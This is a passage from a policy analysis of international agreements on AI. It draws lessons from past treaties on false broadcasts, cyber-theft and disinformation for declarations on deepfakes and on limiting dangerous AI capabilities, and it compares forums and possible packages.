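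The rules also fit some cases badly. Even if Germany and Russia had both been members, Germany would have had no right to make Russia distribute its statement in the Lisa case, because Sputnik's report originated in Russia rather than reaching it from abroad. The rules fit better in an example Baade gives from 1987, when the Soviet agency Novosti reported that the United States had developed a weapon that would kill only Africans. If the United States had joined the treaty, it could have sent its denial to any member state where the story appeared.

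The treaty could still serve as a model despite its lack of use. According to the ACE Project, free-expression campaigners generally distrust an enforceable right of reply because they fear it would stifle debate. The 1953 treaty mostly avoids this problem because it places duties only on governments and the UN and does not require editors to publish anything.

### The promise against commercial cyber theft

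In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that stole trade secrets to help companies compete. They tacitly accepted that hacking for national security would continue. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, writes that no Chinese leader had previously recognised a distinction between commercial and national-security hacking. Britain and Germany soon reached similar agreements with China, according to World Politics Review's *Expanding International Norms After the U.S.-China Cybertheft Agreement*.

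Two months later, at Antalya in Turkey, the G20 leaders affirmed in almost the same words that no country should conduct or support such theft. Burke thinks they probably would not have done so without the earlier deal between the United States and China.

The communiqué (G20, 2015) omits the word "knowingly", which makes its wording slightly stricter than the original's. But the leaders arranged no follow-up on cyber theft, although elsewhere in the document they asked the World Trade Organization and two other bodies to keep reporting on trade restrictions, and the OECD and the International Labour Organization to monitor progress on youth unemployment.

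The best-known measurement comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese state interests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* summarises the result as a drop from 60 or 70 break-ins a month to about five a month two years later. But 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

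FireEye's monthly figures must count break-ins still under way, as its heading, "Active Network Compromises", suggests. SecurityWeek reports that FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins in total, and at 60 new ones a month the hackers would have passed that number in less than five months. The monthly figures could therefore have fallen partly because victims removed intruders sooner. The figures for early 2016 were also probably incomplete, because intruders can stay hidden for months. FireEye's data came largely from its own customers and investigations, and it had a better view of some regions than others.

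Even if the fall in Chinese cyberattacks was as large as it looked, the deal was only one possible cause. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that former officials and security experts had various theories about the cause. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, adds in *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the hackers may have become stealthier or moved to other targets.

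| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The Obama–Xi deal | Activity was very low in the months after it | The fall began more than a year earlier |
| American pressure | The fall began after the US indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and steepened in July 2015 after Obama had authorised sanctions | China was reorganising its hacking at the same time |
| Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign | They centralised cyber operations and discouraged officers from hacking for private gain | FireEye saw no coordinated change among the groups still active |
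| Better concealment | A senior US official described the attacks as fewer but more focused | Outsiders can hardly count what they cannot detect |
| New targets | Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported nearly three times as much Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms in early 2016 | This came long after the fall began |

Judging by the timing, American pressure and Chinese reforms probably mattered more than the deal itself. The deal may still have helped by letting China accept restraint without admitting to past theft.

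The United States later accused China of breaking the agreement. In December 2018 Britain said that a hacking campaign linked to China's security ministry was inconsistent with China's promise to Britain and with the G20 text. HCSS (2021), a study by a Dutch security think tank, argues that worsening relations and the tariff war gave China less reason to comply.

Loose wording also made compliance hard to judge. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* finds fairly limited evidence that China blatantly broke the deal. But it argues that China exploited words such as "knowingly", which may have encouraged it to make its operations more deniable. In 2017 American prosecutors charged people linked to a private Chinese security company with hacking foreign firms. Burke points out that Obama and Xi never defined the line between commercial and security spying, and that much new technology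 has both civilian and military uses. A government that steals a chip design can therefore say it wanted the design for its army.

### The UN norms of 2015 and the trade in hacking tools

At Antalya, the G20 leaders also endorsed a set of 11 voluntary norms for state conduct online. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed on them at the UN earlier that year. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. They should also weigh all the relevant information, including the difficulty of attribution, before blaming another state for an incident.

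On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. States have since reaffirmed the report's norms several times. This gives victims agreed language to use in a complaint, but it has not prevented further attacks.

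A German study, *Transnationale Verantwortung und Normemergenz im Cyberraum*, used four short case studies and data on cyber conflicts from 2014 to 2016 to look for effects of the norm about territory. It found some signs that governments held others responsible after an attack, but hardly any that the norm shaped behaviour beforehand. Russia and China in particular weakened it by working through non-state hackers. The data end a year after the UN experts reported, so they are a better test of the older idea behind the norm than of the 2015 text.

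Under another of the 11 norms, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools, which is a small non-proliferation promise. Britain and France took up part of that problem in February 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks about companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. The best-known product is Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Several governments have used it against journalists and opposition politicians. In April 2025, 21 states initially backed a voluntary code of practice that covers export controls, oversight of a state's own agencies, and care in choosing suppliers.

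The Pall Mall Process does not ask governments to give up hacking tools. Israel, an important supplier, did not sign the launch declaration, and outsiders have trouble measuring any effect because the trade is secret. But governments are the main customers for commercial spyware, so even a few can take business from the worst companies by refusing to buy from them. The same approach could work against firms that sell disinformation campaigns to governments. It would do much less about deepfake tools in general, because anyone can download them for free.

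### The UN resolutions on disinformation

In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Pakistan-led resolution on disinformation. It called on states to counter disinformation in line with human rights law and asked the Secretary-General for a report, but it created no procedure for complaints.

Ukraine, together with states such as Britain, Japan and Poland, has promoted a separate resolution on disinformation at the UN Human Rights Council since 2022, and the Council adopted an updated version in July 2026. According to Смородська (2026), *В ООН оновили резолюцію про дезінформацію*, a report for the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал based on comments from Ukraine's foreign ministry, the update takes account of AI and synthetic content and adds provisions on protecting people harmed by disinformation and making digital content more transparent. It also repeats that governments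 must not use the fight against disinformation as a pretext to limit free expression.

These resolutions have kept the subject on the UN's agenda, but they give a government almost nothing it can use on the day a forged video appears. The UN's newest project will be an exchange through which researchers and officials share studies, tools and training materials, according to Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026), and it is not meant for emergencies either.

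### How governments have abused "false news" rules

The OSCE, a security organisation whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, has warned that some governments may exploit limits on disinformation to restrict free expression. Russia has since done so. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, it made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. That December, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for an online broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. Russian officials had dismissed the evidence as staged.

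Russia is still a party to the 1936 treaty against false broadcasts. Its demand to make malicious deepfakes an international crime deserves suspicion, because the same courts would decide which recordings were false. A promise to stop or punish false material gives a government much more power over its own citizens than a promise to distribute corrections or refrain from making forgeries.

### What could carry over to deepfakes

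**Correction** looks like the most useful provision to borrow, with some changes. Five days is far too long, and the 1953 treaty covers only material from news agencies and correspondents, which would exclude a video that an anonymous user posts online. It also requires governments to release a correction without requiring the complaining state to prove anything about the facts. A modern clause could look like this:

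> **Illustration 4, a clause on correction.** If one of our governments states that a recording of its officials is synthetic, it may send the others the recording, a short correction and its technical evidence. Each recipient will pass these to the main broadcasters and online platforms in its territory within 24 hours, and may add its own assessment. Nobody will have to publish the correction or remove the recording.

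Large countries would gain little from this procedure, since platforms already respond to them. A small country might gain more, because a foreign platform may ignore its embassy but not a message from the platform's own government. The main danger is that a politician will use the procedure to call a genuine recording fake. The requirement to supply evidence makes this harder, and other governments have the right to add an assessment, so they need not help spread the false claim.

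Governments could use an existing network to alert each other to suspicious recordings and check leaders' recorded statements. The UN opened a worldwide directory of contact points in 2024 as part of its talks on cyber security, and more than 100 states have named officials for it. Using the directory would avoid creating the new institution that Washington objects to. A government could still answer falsely, but there would be a record of its answer.

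Attribution is the weakest part of the cyber agreements. The treaties of 1936 and 1953 largely avoid the need for it. The 1936 treaty requires a government to act against false broadcasts from its territory whoever makes them, and the 1953 treaty lets a state issue a correction without knowing who was behind the report. A deepfake clause could similarly oblige a government to investigate once another state sends it evidence that somebody in its territory is running a deepfake fraud, after which the government could no longer claim ignorance. Like police cooperation, the clause should cover only narrow crimes such as fraud and sexual abuse.

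A promise by states not to fake the words of foreign officials would follow the Antalya text most closely. The wording should cover contractors, since both China and Russia have worked through nominally private hackers. It should also avoid tests of motive, which allowed China to argue about commercial espionage. The G20 could improve on its 2015 text by asking for a yearly public report on suspected violations. Judging by what happened after 2015, the promise would have most effect if the United States and China agreed on it first, and if breaking it brought serious penalties, such as sanctions.

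## Whether to declare without verification, in which forum, and in one text or two

Governments continue to make promises about AI that nobody can check. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer thought about a strike before pressing the button. Drafters of a declaration have to decide whether such promises are worth having, who should make them, and whether dangerous capabilities and deepfakes belong in the same text.

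### Is an unverified promise better than none?

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that soft law is quicker to negotiate than a treaty, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn about an uncertain subject before committing further. These advantages suit AI well, since a compute threshold could be out of date before enough states had ratified a treaty containing it.

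A promise also settles what counts as a breach. If a government has promised not to let companies publish dangerous models and then lets one do so, other governments can complain without first having to argue that the act was wrong. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China whose members cannot shut down one another's AI development. A government's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation, which matters most if the government still gains from trading with the others.

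A declaration can come before verification. In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China begin research on verification at the time of their first joint declaration, but test ways of checking chip use only two stages later, when they negotiate limits. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something similar for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Each side would announce small conciliatory steps that left it able to defend itself, take them without waiting for a deal, and invite the other to respond. A government can learn this way, at little risk, whether its rival will reciprocate, if it can see the response.

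The most serious objection to unverified promises is that a state often cannot tell whether others are keeping them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that nobody has the power to enforce. Special hardware in AI chips would show whether each state was keeping the rules, and states would comply because the others would otherwise stop complying too. Without the hardware, that threat disappears, because an honest government goes on holding back, unaware that its rival has cheated, and the rival faces no consequences.

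George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a related doubt in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states keep most of their agreements largely because most agreements ask for little more than states would have done anyway, and that more demanding agreements need enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. If every government kept an unverified AI declaration, the most likely explanation would be that the declaration had changed very little. AI companies' voluntary promises give some support to this view, since Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading companies fell short of their commitments to invest in safety.

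A declaration could also give false comfort. A health minister who believes that governments have stopped AI from helping bioterrorists may spend less on screening DNA orders. Diplomacy can also take effort away from national rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on governing AI at home, because opportunities for international cooperation will be brief and a country with working rules is better placed to use them. It is hard to know how often diplomacy displaces national rules, because nobody can identify the laws that would have passed without a declaration. A declaration that asks governments to pass specific laws would at least direct effort towards national rules.

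Much depends on what a government loses if it keeps its promise and its rival does not. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth *b* to a government and that holding back alone costs it *c*, both compared with having no promise at all. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, the promise is worth making when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c ÷ (b + c)

A government gives up little by not forging speeches by foreign leaders, so *c* might be a quarter of *b*, and the government would need to be only 20% confident that its rival will keep the promise. For a halt to AI training, *c* might be nine times *b*, and it would need to be 90% confident. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. These values of *b* and *c* are invented, but the contrast between the two promises is realistic. Because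 verification raises *p*, a halt to training has no chance of working without it, though a promise about forgeries probably could.

An expiry date would limit the damage from a promise that turned out badly. Finke recommends a fixed period for limits on AI training, after which a new organisation would set conditions for developing AI safely. A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so a member that saw an outsider start building one could leave in time to stay ahead. But companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months of a fixed period preparing to race.

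### Who can block a text, and who has no seat

| Forum | Who can block a text? | Who has no seat? |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | No single state; more than a third of those voting, if it is a security matter | Companies and Taiwan |
| G20 | Any member; the chair can also neglect the subject | About half of the UN's members, and in 2026 South Africa |
| Group of willing states | Nobody, but any state can stay out | States that decline, often including the leading AI powers |
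| United States and China | Either of them | Everybody else |

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) concede that smaller clubs can move faster, but argue for the UN because only it has the legitimacy that comes from including everyone. By their count, 118 countries have no part in existing international AI governance initiatives, and more than 150 have no major computing hub. Universal membership also helps prevent companies from evading rules by moving abroad, since a country that had no say in a rule has little reason to turn away a company that wants to escape it.

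The UN would be slow, however. Camelli and de Mooij want the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to spend 24 months producing a "roadmap" for the Assembly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would fall ninefold in that time. The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. A seat also doesn't guarantee much influence, since Natorski finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant AI efforts.

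The G20 has a better record of agreement on AI than its quarrels suggest. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) covers 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024, none of which described AI governance as a race or rivalry. Turobov thinks this shared language could constrain governments' later choices. It did not constrain them much at the time, since the United States imposed sweeping controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022.

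The American G20 presidency has produced mixed results. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* reports that technology ministers agreed on a set of "Carolina Principles" for emerging technologies, but trade ministers could not agree on forced labour. The finance ministers' meeting ended with a chair's statement recording China's objections to several paragraphs. Such a statement can get around a veto, but it does not commit every member. The United States also excluded South Africa from the year's meetings. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reports that the heads of international organisations are also missing from the Miami guest list, although leaders would normally ask these organisations to follow up a promise.

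A group of willing states avoids vetoes. It can admit companies, and also Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a discussion of world trade in which participants thought consensus gives legitimacy but increasingly leads to paralysis. Many favoured smaller agreements that any country could join later. Such agreements work better for deepfakes than for non-proliferation, because countries with good laws on sexual deepfakes can help their own victims whatever the rest do, while a single country that lets a company publish a dangerous model can undo the restraint of all the others.

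That is a good reason to start non-proliferation with the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues note that some treaty proposals also describe two-party agreements as more feasible in the short term. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Their talks in Shenzhen in November were also meant to cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

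Private talks seem easier for Washington than public rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the first of these talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 19 November he again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before something goes wrong.

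The United States and China have agreed on little so far. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An understanding between two countries also has a limited life. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two stopped developing stronger models but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The other 191 UN members would also live under rules they had no part in writing.

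### One text or two

Joining non-proliferation and deepfakes in one declaration lets governments trade. Take three imaginary countries and score each text by how much the country gains from it, with a negative score meaning that it would rather have no text:

| Country | Non-proliferation text | Broad deepfake text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which has frontier developers | +3 | −1 | +2 |
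| B, which has none | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| C, which strongly protects speech | +2 | −5 | −3 |

If only A and B negotiate by consensus, each text fails alone, but a joint text passes because both countries gain overall. If C joins, the joint text fails too, so the dispute over speech also blocks the limits on weapons. The negotiators could save the joint text by narrowing the deepfake part to fraud and sexual images. If A, B and C scored this narrower part at 0, +2 and +1, their totals would be +3, +1 and +3, and all three would accept.

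The scores are made up, and the weak point is probably country B. Probably few developing countries want rules on deepfakes badly enough to accept limits on AI models in return. Their governments have mostly asked for access to AI, so an offer of computing time or training would probably win more support than a clause on deepfakes.

The two subjects also involve different people and evidence, so a negotiator who understands one may know little about the other. Limits on model weights involve AI companies, chip makers and export officials, and the evidence comes from tests and data centres. Deepfake cases involve platforms, police and victims, and the evidence is a recording and its history. A joint text could also make the deepfake part harder to pass in the General Assembly, because the whole declaration might count as a security matter and need a two-thirds majority.

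Camelli and de Mooij suggest a compromise of one framework with several annexes. One annex would contain a common system for evaluating frontier models, and another a declaration on "information integrity", covering watermarks, elections and the duties of platforms. They argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives together in this way. Separate annexes would let specialists draft each part. But an annex on political communication would cover the questions on which governments disagree most, so the proposed declaration would need to be much narrower.

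Annexes also weaken the trade if governments can accept one and refuse the other. Country B would accept the deepfake rules and ignore the limits on models. Sponsors could prevent this by reserving some benefit, such as subsidised computing time, for countries that accept both. But they cannot entirely control whether the Assembly splits the text, because its rules let any delegate ask for separate votes on parts of a draft. If somebody objects, the members vote on whether to allow separate votes.

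Two texts therefore look safer, unless the deepfake part is very narrow or the sponsors plan a specific trade that requires both subjects in one text.

### Three sample packages

The packages below are illustrations. Each combines the three choices differently.

| | Two-power understanding | G20 declaration | Assembly framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who adopts it** | The United States and China; others may join later | G20 leaders, in 2027 | The General Assembly |
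| **Dangerous capabilities** | No publication of weights that give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon; prompt warning of stolen weights | Encouragement to test models before publishing their weights | An annex with the same limit on publication, and a fund for access to AI |
| **Deepfakes** | Nothing | National laws against sexual deepfakes; no state forgeries of foreign officials | A separate annex on sexual deepfakes and corrections |
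| **Checks** | Publication is visible; reports of theft depend on trust | A yearly report by each government | Yearly reports; the UN's scientific panel studies verification |
| **Duration** | Two years, with four months' notice to leave | No end date | A review every two years |

The two-power understanding would probably do the most for non-proliferation, because it would cover the companies that develop most frontier models and most of the capable open-weight ones. Both governments could watch for breaches without inspectors, and neither would have to join a new institution. But a dispute over trade or Taiwan could suddenly end the understanding. It would also do nothing for victims of deepfakes, and developers in France or the United Arab Emirates could still publish whatever their own governments allowed.

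The G20 declaration's gains would come mostly from its deepfake clauses. Members already agree on much of what a law against sexual deepfakes should contain, and a government can keep a promise not to forge foreign officials' words without giving up much. The need for consensus would probably leave the sentence on testing too weak to restrain anybody. Leaders could then announce that they had acted on AI proliferation when they had only encouraged companies to be careful, which is the false comfort that critics of unverified promises fear. The British chair would do better to drop that sentence than to accept a weak one.

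The Assembly framework would give every UN member a say, poorer countries something in return for restraint, the scientific panel a reason to work on verification, and national legislators a definition to borrow. Its main weakness is that the United States would probably vote against it and refuse to pay into the fund. The sponsors might still win a two-thirds majority, but the political commitments in the annex on dangerous capabilities would then apply mainly to countries that have no such models to publish.

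Governments can pursue more than one package at once. American and Chinese officials could work on model weights while the G20 worked on sexual deepfakes, and failure in one set of talks need not stop the other.
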